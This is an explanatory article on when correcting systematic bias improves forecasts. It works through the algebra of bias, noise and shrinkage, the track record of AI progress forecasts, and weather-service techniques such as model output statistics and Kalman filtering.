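# Statistical correction of systematically signed errors in technology forecasts

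## What is a systematically signed error, and when does correcting it help?

Forecast bias is the tendency of a forecaster, a panel or a computer model to miss in the same direction. A weather model may run too warm at one station every winter, and railway planners may underestimate costs much as the planners of earlier railways did. A statistician can try to remove the bias by measuring the average error in past forecasts and adjusting the next forecast to offset it. Meteorologists have made such corrections since the 1970s, and transport ministries, economists and forecasting platforms have developed their own. Correction is appealing for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), which have mostly, though not always, underestimated progress. But it can also make forecasts worse, and a little algebra shows at what point it does.

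### Signed error, bias and calibration

A signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, with its plus or minus sign kept. If a forecaster expects an AI system to score 50% on a test and it scores 60%, the signed error is +10 percentage points. A positive error on an AI question therefore means that progress was faster than forecast. The textbook chapter *Residual diagnostics* uses the same convention. Meteorologists usually subtract the outcome from the forecast, as in *Forecast verification*, a guide from the international working group JWGFVR, so a positive bias in a weather paper tends to mean that the forecasts were too high.

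Bias is the average signed error that a forecaster would make over many similar questions. It can't be observed directly, so analysts estimate it from a limited number of past cases. In *An assessment of Bayesian bias estimator for numerical weather prediction*, Son, Hou and Toth (2008) distinguish this estimate from the true bias, which is a long-run expectation, and warn that a small, unrepresentative sample can put the estimate far from the truth. Random error is what remains of each error after the bias is removed. It differs from question to question and averages out to zero. A training page from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, compares the two to throwing a ball, where practice can correct a flaw in the thrower's style but not the effect of gusts of wind.

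Bias is different from inaccuracy. For example, one forecaster's errors on four test-score questions, measured as actual score minus forecast, might be +6, +5, +6 and +7 points, while another's are +12, −12, +10 and −10. The first forecaster is biased, with an average error of +6, but precise, because every error is within a point of that average. The second has an average error of zero but is much less accurate, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) of 122, compared with 36.5 for the first. Adding 6 points to each of the first forecaster's numbers would have cut the mean squared error from 36.5 to 0.5, but adding a constant would not have improved the second forecaster's numbers, because their errors already average zero.

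Real records usually look more like the second forecaster's. JWGFVR gives an example of ten temperature forecasts that were on average 0.8 °C too warm, with a root mean squared error of 3.2 °C. Subtracting 0.8 °C from each forecast with hindsight would lower the mean squared error only from 10 to about 9.4. According to UCAR, bias makes up 10–20% of weather models' total error under most conditions.

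Probability forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecasts state. Of all the events given a 30% chance, for example, about 30% should occur. If 45% occur, the forecasts at that level are too low, and the average signed error (outcome minus forecast, with outcomes coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not) is +0.15. A forecaster can have no overall bias and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that events given 20% happen 10% of the time and events given 80% happen 90% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the errors average to zero, but every forecast is too close to 50%. Adding a constant to all the forecasts would reduce the error at one level and increase it at the other.

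### The scale of the correction

A past error of +10 points, from a forecast of 50% to an outcome of 60%, permits at least three readings. The forecaster may be 10 points too low everywhere, or too low by a factor of 1.2, or too low by a fixed amount in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability or percentage score written as a fraction. Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.405, which is the same as multiplying the odds by 1.5. All three readings fit the past error perfectly, but they give different corrections to the next forecast:

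| Next forecast | Add 10 points | Multiply by 1.2 | Raise log-odds by 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 92% | 102% | 110.4% | 94.5% |

The choice of correction method matters mainly for forecasts near 0 or 100%. Two of the methods turn a forecast of 92% into an impossible score, and adding a constant more than triples a forecast of 4%. A forecast shifted in log-odds always stays between 0 and 100%, because equal steps in log-odds become smaller steps in percentage points as the forecast approaches either limit.

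When a ratio is used to correct percentages, the result also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Counted as failures, the same past error is a fall from 50% to 40%, a factor of 0.8. Applied to a forecast of 8% failures, that factor gives 6.4% failures and so 93.6% successes, whereas the ratio for successes gave 110.4%. For quantities with a floor at zero and no ceiling, such as costs and waiting times, a ratio is often the natural choice, and JWGFVR recommends it for quantities bounded at zero. A ratio suits Celsius temperatures badly because their zero is arbitrary. In the ten-forecast example, the average forecast is 1.06 times the average observation in Celsius but only about 1.03 times in Fahrenheit.

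A yes-or-no event resolves to 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite, so an analyst cannot average the errors of single events on that scale and must instead find the shift that best fits a batch of resolved questions. Any choice of scale assumes that a particular quantity stays constant from one question to the next, and an analyst cannot test that assumption with only a few past errors from the middle of the range.

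### When subtracting the average error helps

Suppose a forecaster has bias b, and the random part of each error has standard deviation s, a measure of its typical size. The expected squared error of an uncorrected forecast is then b² + s². Katsikopoulos and Syntetos (2016), in *Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Demand Forecasting*, stress that the two terms count equally, and that supply-chain forecasters who concentrate on bias tend to neglect the variance, s².

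Now take n past errors, independent of one another, and add their mean to the next forecast. That subtracts the same mean from the next error. On average the mean equals b, so the bias disappears. The mean also contains some leftover noise, because n random errors never cancel exactly, and the variance of that noise is s²/n. The next forecast carries its own random error plus this imported noise, and its expected squared error becomes

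s² + s²/n = s²(1 + 1/n).

The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* gives the same factor, under a square root, for the uncertainty of any forecast that is a sample mean. Comparing the two expressions shows that the correction helps only if b² exceeds s²/n, which means the bias must be larger in magnitude than the standard error of its estimate, s/√n.

With a bias of 6 points, a standard deviation of 10 and eight past errors, correction reduces the expected squared error by about 17%, from 36 + 100 = 136 to 100 × 1.125 = 112.5. Three past errors would have been enough for the correction to help. If the bias is only 2 points, correcting with eight past errors raises the expected squared error from 104 to 112.5, and the analyst would need more than 25 past errors for the correction to reduce it.

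Correcting with a single past error is the extreme case, because it doubles the random variance. Economists often do this by adding a model's latest error to its next forecasts, which they call intercept correction. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tried it on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, fitted to data up to 1979 and used to forecast the years to 1993. Twelve quarters ahead, the uncorrected forecasts of earnings were about 9% too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 4%. Adding the latest error at every step cut the bias to about 3% but raised the standard deviation to about 12%, so the typical error grew from 9.6% to 12.6%. Adding the average of the last four errors instead left a bias of about 4% and a standard deviation of 8%, for a typical error of 9.0%, slightly below that of the uncorrected model.

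The condition refers to the true bias, but the analyst has only an estimate of it. If errors follow a bell curve, an unbiased forecaster's average error will exceed one standard error in about a third of records, so an analyst who corrects whenever this happens will correct about a third of the forecasters who need no correction. The average error of the ten temperature forecasts, 0.8 °C, is below even this threshold, since its standard error is about 1.0 °C, so there is no good reason to shift the eleventh forecast.

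### Partial correction

Between ignoring an uncertain correction and applying it in full lies the option of applying a fraction k of it, which statisticians call shrinkage. The part of the bias left uncorrected then adds (1−k)²b² to the expected squared error, while the imported noise adds k²s²/n. The sum is smallest when

k = b² / (b² + s²/n).

Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate*, derived this formula to decide how much of a climate model's predicted change to believe. The algebra is the same, with the predicted change in place of the bias. When the bias equals its standard error, k is one half. In the example with a bias of 6, k is 0.74 and the expected squared error is 109.3, slightly below the 112.5 from full correction. With a bias of 2, k is only 0.24 and the expected squared error is 103.0, compared with 112.5 from full correction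 and 104 from no correction. Shrinkage gains little over full correction when the evidence is strong, and is mainly useful for preventing the damage that full correction does when the evidence is weak.

Because k depends on the unknown b, the obvious remedy is to calculate k from the estimate of b. Jewson and Hawkins (2009) tested this in *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator*, simulating a thousand samples of ten for each of many true ratios of signal to standard error. When the ratio was near 1, this method did better than either ignoring the estimate or using it in full. It never did very badly, but it was not the best of the five methods compared at any ratio. Ignoring the estimate was best below a ratio of about 0.74, and using it in full was best above about 2. Between those ratios, the best methods were two more elaborate versions that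 average over the plausible values of the signal and its uncertainty. Since the true ratio is unknown, these limits cannot serve as a strict decision rule, but they support a rough habit of leaving faint biases alone, correcting large ones almost fully and correcting the rest partially.

### What has to stay the same

This algebra assumes that errors are stationary, meaning that future errors come from the same distribution as the past errors used to learn the correction. In practice, the type of question, the forecasting process and conditions in the world must all stay similar.

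Questions under the same label can still differ. JWGFVR warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and skew the result towards the most common kind. If a forecaster is 10 points too low on new AI tests and accurate on old ones, correcting for the average error would leave the new forecasts too low and make the old ones too high. The forecasting process can also change, for instance when a panel gains new members or a forecaster reads about earlier misses and adjusts. Weather services face this problem whenever they upgrade a model, because their stored errors come from the old version. Son and colleagues describe how these services may have to run the new model on past dates to get a fresh set of errors, which takes considerable resources.

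The world is the hardest of the three to check. A correction can help even if the bias changes somewhat. In the worked example, where eight past errors reflect a bias of 6 points, the full correction helps as long as the bias on the next question is above about 4. Below that, the uncorrected forecast is better, and if the bias has changed sign, the correction moves the forecast in the wrong direction. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tested three correction methods on professional forecasts of American inflation that had a clear bias in past data. Some of the corrections lowered the typical error by 5% or more on later data, but no improvement was statistically significant.

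A run of errors with the same sign is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it looks, because chance alone produces short runs. If each error is as likely to be positive as negative, four in a row will share a sign 12.5% of the time and five in a row 6.25%, according to *tackling forecast bias signals and noise* on the trade site FPA Trends. Among sixteen unbiased forecasters who each answer five questions, on average one will miss in the same direction every time.

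Longer runs can arise because errors persist for a while and then change sign. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, re-examine a classic set of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The average of two statistical models was too high in every month from May to December. Eight negative errors in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors of the first four months had averaged +9.5, so an analyst who added that average to the remaining forecasts would have made all eight worse. Each error resembled the one before, so a correction based on the latest error could follow the errors as they changed sign. Adding half of the latest error to the next forecast each month lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 103.

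A single shock can also push many errors the same way at once. If eight AI questions resolve in the same year and one unexpected advance raises all eight results, the record shows eight positive errors but provides something closer to one piece of evidence. Suppose that in the worked example half of the random variance comes from a shock common to the eight past questions, and that the next question falls in a different year with its own shock. Averaging no longer reduces the shared half, so the noise added by the correction rises from 12.5 to 56.25. The eight errors then carry less information than two independent ones would (statisticians call the equivalent number of independent errors the effective sample size). The corrected forecast has an expected squared error of 156.25, compared with 136 for the uncorrected one, so subtracting the average error makes the forecast worse even though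 the bias is still 6 points.

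## In which direction have AI forecasts erred, and by how much?

AI forecasts have mostly been too low for test scores and company revenue, and have tended to be too high for computing power, numbers of research papers and public concern. Only a handful of forecasting exercises have known outcomes, and their errors range from less than one percentage point to more than 60. The results up to 2023 concern much weaker systems than today's, but they show how easily the sign of the error can change.

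### Test scores

The earliest figures come from contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the system.

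For the second round, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) recorded the median forecasts on Hypermind and on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, and Steinhardt's own forecast. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared these forecasts with the outcomes. Forecasters in both rounds were predicting ten to twelve months ahead.

| Benchmark and date | Forecaster | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Signed error (points) |
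|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Video recognition, June 2022 | Hypermind | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| Altered images, June 2022 | Hypermind | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 64.1 | 69.6 | +5.5 |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus | 74 | 69.6 | −4.4 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 72.5 | 86.4 | +13.9 |
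| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt | about 83 | 86.4 | about +3 |

The average error in the first round was +11.6 points, mostly due to MATH. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed, when the previous record was about 7%. Had Google waited one more day, the error on MATH would have been about −6 points instead of +37.6, and the average over the four benchmarks would have been +0.8. A single release date can therefore change the size and even the sign of an error, though the forecasters did badly misjudge what was about to happen.

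In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts two to three years ahead. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3% to the outcome on MATH, and experts had given 21.4%. The probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for the outcome on MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for the one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave an average of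 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

These averages show the direction of the error but not its size in points. If each figure is the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred, an unbiased forecaster's figures would average about 50%, because outcomes would fall above and below the median equally often. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But advances in the same few language models drove all four results, so the questions were not independent and the evidence of bias is weaker than those odds suggest, especially for the experts.

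By 2025 the errors on test scores were more mixed. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, predicting where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with the organisers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
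| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

The four percentage scores have an average error of +6.6 points, with a standard error of about 6.0. By the previous section's standard, that is barely enough evidence to justify any correction. Respondents' reasons for their forecasts also differed between benchmarks. On Cybench, some expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores to avoid drawing attention to their models' hacking abilities. On SWE-Bench Verified, many assumed that scores would climb quickly to the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%, as they had on other benchmarks.

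The errors known so far for 2026 are much larger. Many come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The error for 2026 will therefore be at least +19 points, and AI reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

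Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP forecasting panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). In August 2025, Todd had forecast a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September, 62 points above Todd's forecast, and most of the panel had expected even less than Todd. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated reliability. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) includes a similar forecast, made in January for 50% reliability, that already looked clearly too low by early March.

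Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Adding a fixed number of points would not correct this second mistake, which concerns the scale of the forecast more than its optimism.

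### Revenue, computing power and other measures

Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, carried out the most systematic test for bias on AI questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Prieto examined 69 questions with known outcomes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters made predictions from six months to several years ahead. For each question, Prieto took the Metaculus crowd's final forecast, a probability distribution over possible values, and found the percentile at which the outcome fell. If forecasts are unbiased and their distributions are the right width, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100.

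Across all 69 questions, Prieto could not distinguish the percentiles from an even spread. But this pooled result concealed errors in opposite directions. Benchmark scores had risen faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers in various research fields had grown more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly below forecast, though not by more than chance could explain. The difference between benchmarks and each of the other types was statistically significant in one of Prieto's two tests. In the other test, the difference between benchmarks and economic indicators was slightly less clear. Forecasts that were too high tended to be far too high, with the outcome more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

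Prieto doubts that every one of these questions measured AI progress. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this tournament's results are also dated.

Revenue has since been one of the largest underestimates. The median respondent to the survey on 2025 expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. Part of the error came from old data, because the organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times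 the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. Actual revenue was 1.4 times that.

Forecasts of AI revenue were again too low in 2026. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined at the end of 2026 may be too high.

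Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not erred in a consistent direction. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Respondents to the survey on 2025 expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

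The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, giving errors of +0.40, +0.35 and +0.70. These three errors are poor evidence of bias, because any event that happens produces a positive error unless the forecaster was certain it would.

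Politics and culture have been harder to predict than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario of AI's future, held up, while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone need different methods, and their record is less one-sided. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that 352 AI scientists in an older survey had got the overall pace "just right".

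### Who made the forecast

Different groups can miss in opposite directions on the same question. In the contest to forecast the June 2023 MATH score, the Metaculus median was 4.4 points too high and the Hypermind median was 5.5 points too low. Averaging the two errors would show almost no bias, even though each group was off by about five points.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Progress since *AI 2027* was written has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, although the scenario's revenue figure was too low.

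The gap between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament is in the same direction, but some of it may come from timing. In the first of two forecasting stages, the superforecasters thought it 95% likely that the best score on MATH would still be below 55% in 2024. Minerva scored 50% at about the time these forecasts were due, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it sooner. If so, part of the gap came from a difference in information, and that part could disappear once both groups had read the same news.

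How an analyst collects the forecasts also affects the measured error. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the forecasters on Hypermind did. A year later the experts in the tournament looked better than both the superforecasters and Hypermind. Steinhardt attributes the difference to the fact that the first impression came from casual conversations, whereas the tournament asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

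Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much accuracy can depend on which group is asked. The median forecast for 2025 in the AI Digest survey was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Several months later, with more information, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most LEAP panellists expected less. The survey's respondents were not a representative sample of forecasters. Many had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. However, those who expected this were less accurate than the other respondents, by a small and statistically insignificant amount.

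### Other technologies

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

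The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Raising the superforecasters' climate forecasts to correct for the excessive caution they showed on AI would have made those forecasts worse.

### How reliable the errors are

Early scoring favours positive errors. In October, Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026. Because the record score on a test can only go up, a forecast could already have proved too low by then, but not yet too high. The FrontierMath forecasts that Todd describes were certainly too low, since 94% is far above all of them. But a count of such early results would exaggerate how often forecasters were too low, because overestimates cannot be confirmed until the year ends.

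The measured error depends on the reported outcome, which can be revised or differ between sources. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld score for 2025 as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the error from +6.3 to +12.6 points. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute gave 33% for GPT-5.2. According to a reader's comment on the institute's report, the 33% came from solving five of 15 problems. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven points, which is half the median expert's forecast.

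Changing a benchmark can make a correct forecast look wrong. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of public records on AI progress up to August 2026. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's time horizon, and for these systems a doubling on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3-fold on the new one. If a forecaster correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old version, but METR replaced that version before the outcome was known, the rise on the new version would be about twelvefold and the forecast would look too low. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems, and the data are consistent with a rise on the new version of anywhere from 8-fold to 18-fold.

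Costa made a similar comparison between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six systems. The gap between the two benchmarks was roughly the same for strong and weak systems in log-odds, but not in percentage points. This supports using log-odds to carry an error from one benchmark to another, but only weakly, because Costa calculates that six systems are too few to reliably detect a departure of less than about 25% from a constant gap. MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning, so the two benchmarks measure slightly different abilities.

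The measurements are also concentrated in a few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The sample has 16 sources, but by Costa's measure, the inverse of the sum of their squared shares, it is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 sources of equal size. If METR's choice of tasks made progress look faster than it was, all 52 results would share that bias, and collecting more results from METR would not average it out.

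Forecasting exercises overlap in the same way. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the 2022 tournament, and Minerva's result affected both. FrontierMath appears in the survey on 2025 and in LEAP. These exercises therefore contain fewer independent errors than their number suggests.

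## How do weather services correct the errors of their models?

Weather services have far more past errors to learn from than AI forecasters do. The services' computer models simulate the atmosphere on a grid of points and produce new forecasts for thousands of places several times a day. Instruments on the ground record the outcomes within hours or days, and the services use the differences between forecasts and outcomes to correct the next forecast.

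The standard method is model output statistics (MOS), a regression of observed weather on a weather model's past forecasts. The American meteorologists Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry described it in a 1972 paper, but it was already in use by then. Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* dates the first operational MOS forecasts to February 1969. These forecasts gave the probability of rain or snow in the eastern United States.

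### How model output statistics works

Many of a weather model's errors recur because its terrain is less detailed than the real terrain. Keller, Rajczak and colleagues (2020), in *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography*, matched 290 Swiss weather stations with the nearest grid points of two models. The largest altitude difference between a station and its grid point was 934 m in the finer model, whose grid points are 2.2 km apart, and 1,687 m in the coarser one. A forecast for a valley floor may therefore describe the air on a slope far above it, and will err in much the same way every time cold air settles in the valley.

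To correct such errors, a service archives the model's forecasts and pairs each one with the weather that the station later observed. It then sorts the pairs into groups of similar cases. Dallavalle describes separate equations for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), for the warm and cool halves of the year and, where there were enough data, for each station. About 200 cases per station were enough for the early wind equations. For rare conditions such as low cloud, developers pooled many stations into one equation. Within each group the service fits

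ŷ = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₖxₖ,

where ŷ is the corrected forecast, the x's are predictors, and the a's are the coefficients that minimise the squared errors over the archive. Most predictors come from the weather model, such as its forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind, but they can include the station's latest observation or the time of year. The software adds predictors one at a time, always choosing the one that removes most of the remaining error. For daily maximum temperatures, early developers settled on ten. When the weather model next runs, the service puts the new output into the equation.

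The simplest version has a single predictor, the model's own temperature forecast f, so that ŷ = α + βf. The constant α corrects an offset, and the slope β corrects temperature swings that are too large or too small. Suppose that five past forecasts for a station turned out as follows, in °C:

| Forecast | Observed | Signed error | Error left after adding the average error | Error left after regression |
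|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 6.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 11.4 | −2.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 18 | 15.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 |

The forecasts were 1 °C too warm on average, but the cold ones were slightly too cold and the warm ones much too warm. Subtracting 1 °C from every forecast lowers the mean squared error from 2.6 to 1.6 but makes the two coldest forecasts worse. The regression ŷ = 1.0 + 0.8f lowers the mean squared error to 0.32. It would change a new forecast of 20 °C to 17 °C and one of 0 °C to 1 °C.

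Five pairs are far too few in practice, and a regression fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data. Kalnay (2003), in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts*, recommends fitting the equation to nine tenths of the archive, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

The slope also corrects for the loss of information at long lead times. At a long enough lead time, the model's forecast is unrelated to the actual weather. If the forecasts still vary as much as the weather does, with variance v, and have bias b, their expected squared error is 2v + b². A regression on such forecasts finds a slope near zero and so predicts the seasonal average, which has an expected squared error of v. MOS equations for longer lead times therefore move forecasts closer to the average, by an amount that the regression determines.

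For yes-or-no events such as rain, the first developers coded the outcome as 1 or 0 and used the same linear regression. The resulting probabilities could be negative or greater than 1. Logistic regression avoids this by modeling the log-odds, instead of the probability, as a linear function of the predictors. The German weather service's ModelMIX system uses logistic regression to forecast the chance that wind gusts will exceed each of its warning thresholds.

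### How much the correction gains

Kalnay reports a comparison of one-day-ahead temperature forecasts at eight American stations in July and August 1997. The raw model had a root mean squared error of 5.36 °C. MOS, which used more than ten predictors and several years of training data, reduced this by 57%, to 2.29 °C. The squared error fell by 82%, far more than the 10–20% that UCAR attributes to bias under most conditions. The difference probably comes partly from local mismatches between grid and station, and partly from the extra predictors, which let MOS correct errors that vary from day to day. But eight stations in one summer are a small sample, and weather models have improved a great deal since.

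More recent gains are smaller but still large. In Switzerland, Keller and colleagues improved the finer model's temperature forecasts by 24%, as measured by a score that compares the whole range of forecast possibilities with the outcome. They had already adjusted the raw forecasts for differences in altitude, the most obvious correction, before measuring this gain. The forecasts improved at every station in winter and spring and at more than 98% of stations in summer and autumn.

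Correction has not replaced better models or human judgment. In American records up to the late 1990s, local forecasters who could see the MOS forecasts did better than MOS, and MOS did considerably better than the raw model. Kalnay attributes most of the long-term improvement in forecasts to better weather models.

### Updating the correction every day

A standard MOS equation keeps the same coefficients for years and gives an old error as much influence as a new one. A Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, revises the correction after every observation. In its simplest form it tracks only the bias:

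new bias estimate = old estimate + K × (latest signed error − old estimate).

The gain K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new error moves the bias estimate. It equals P/(P + r), where P is the variance of the bias estimate and r is the variance of the random errors. After each update, P falls to (1 − K)P. Before the next update, the filter adds a small amount q to P to allow for drift in the bias since the last observation.

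If random errors have a standard deviation of 3 °C (r = 9) and the bias drifts by about 0.3 °C a day (q ≈ 0.1), the gain settles at 0.1. A forecast that is 3 °C too cold then raises a bias estimate of +1 °C to +1.2 °C. If the true bias suddenly shifts, the filter corrects about half of the shift within a week and 90% within 22 days. If the filter assumes no drift, the gain keeps shrinking and the estimate approaches the plain average of all past errors. A gain of 1 gives the economists' intercept correction.

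Kalnay applies the same idea to regression coefficients. In the 1997 comparison, a filter that used only the model's temperature as a predictor had a root mean squared error of 3.07 °C after a few days of learning. This closed most of the gap between the raw model's error and that of MOS, though MOS remained clearly better.

### Correcting the spread as well as the average

Most services now run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, is supposed to show how uncertain the weather is, but it is often too narrow. Ensemble MOS corrects the average and the spread together. For temperature it produces a bell curve with

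mean = α + β × (ensemble mean)

standard deviation = √(γ² + δ² × (ensemble standard deviation)²).

The service chooses all four coefficients to give the best score on past forecasts. If γ is 1.5 and δ is 1.2, for example, an ensemble with a standard deviation of 1 °C becomes a forecast with a standard deviation of 1.9 °C. The range that should contain the temperature nine times out of ten widens from about 1.6 °C either side of the mean to about 3.2 °C. Correcting only the mean would improve the central forecast but leave users too confident in it.

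The equations can also include a second model. When Keller and colleagues combined the two Swiss ensembles in this way, the gain over the finer model's raw forecasts rose from 24% to about 30%. The regression set each model's weight from its record, so nobody had to decide in advance which one to trust at each station.

### When the weather model changes

All these corrections assume that the weather model stays much the same. Suppose that a new version no longer has the faults in the five-day example and correctly forecasts 20 °C. The old equation would change that to 17 °C, creating an error of 3 °C. Glahn made this point in 1968, when first presenting the method, and later suspected that changes to the model had caused some of the biases left in early MOS forecasts. According to Kalnay, the corrections work best when they are trained on several years of data from an unchanged model and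 then applied to that same model. But a service that stopped changing its model to protect the corrections would give up the main source of better forecasts. *What is MOS?*, a guide from the American weather agency NOAA, lists model changes and unusual climatic conditions among the things that MOS cannot account for. The second limitation matters most when a correction learned in today's climate has to work in a different one.

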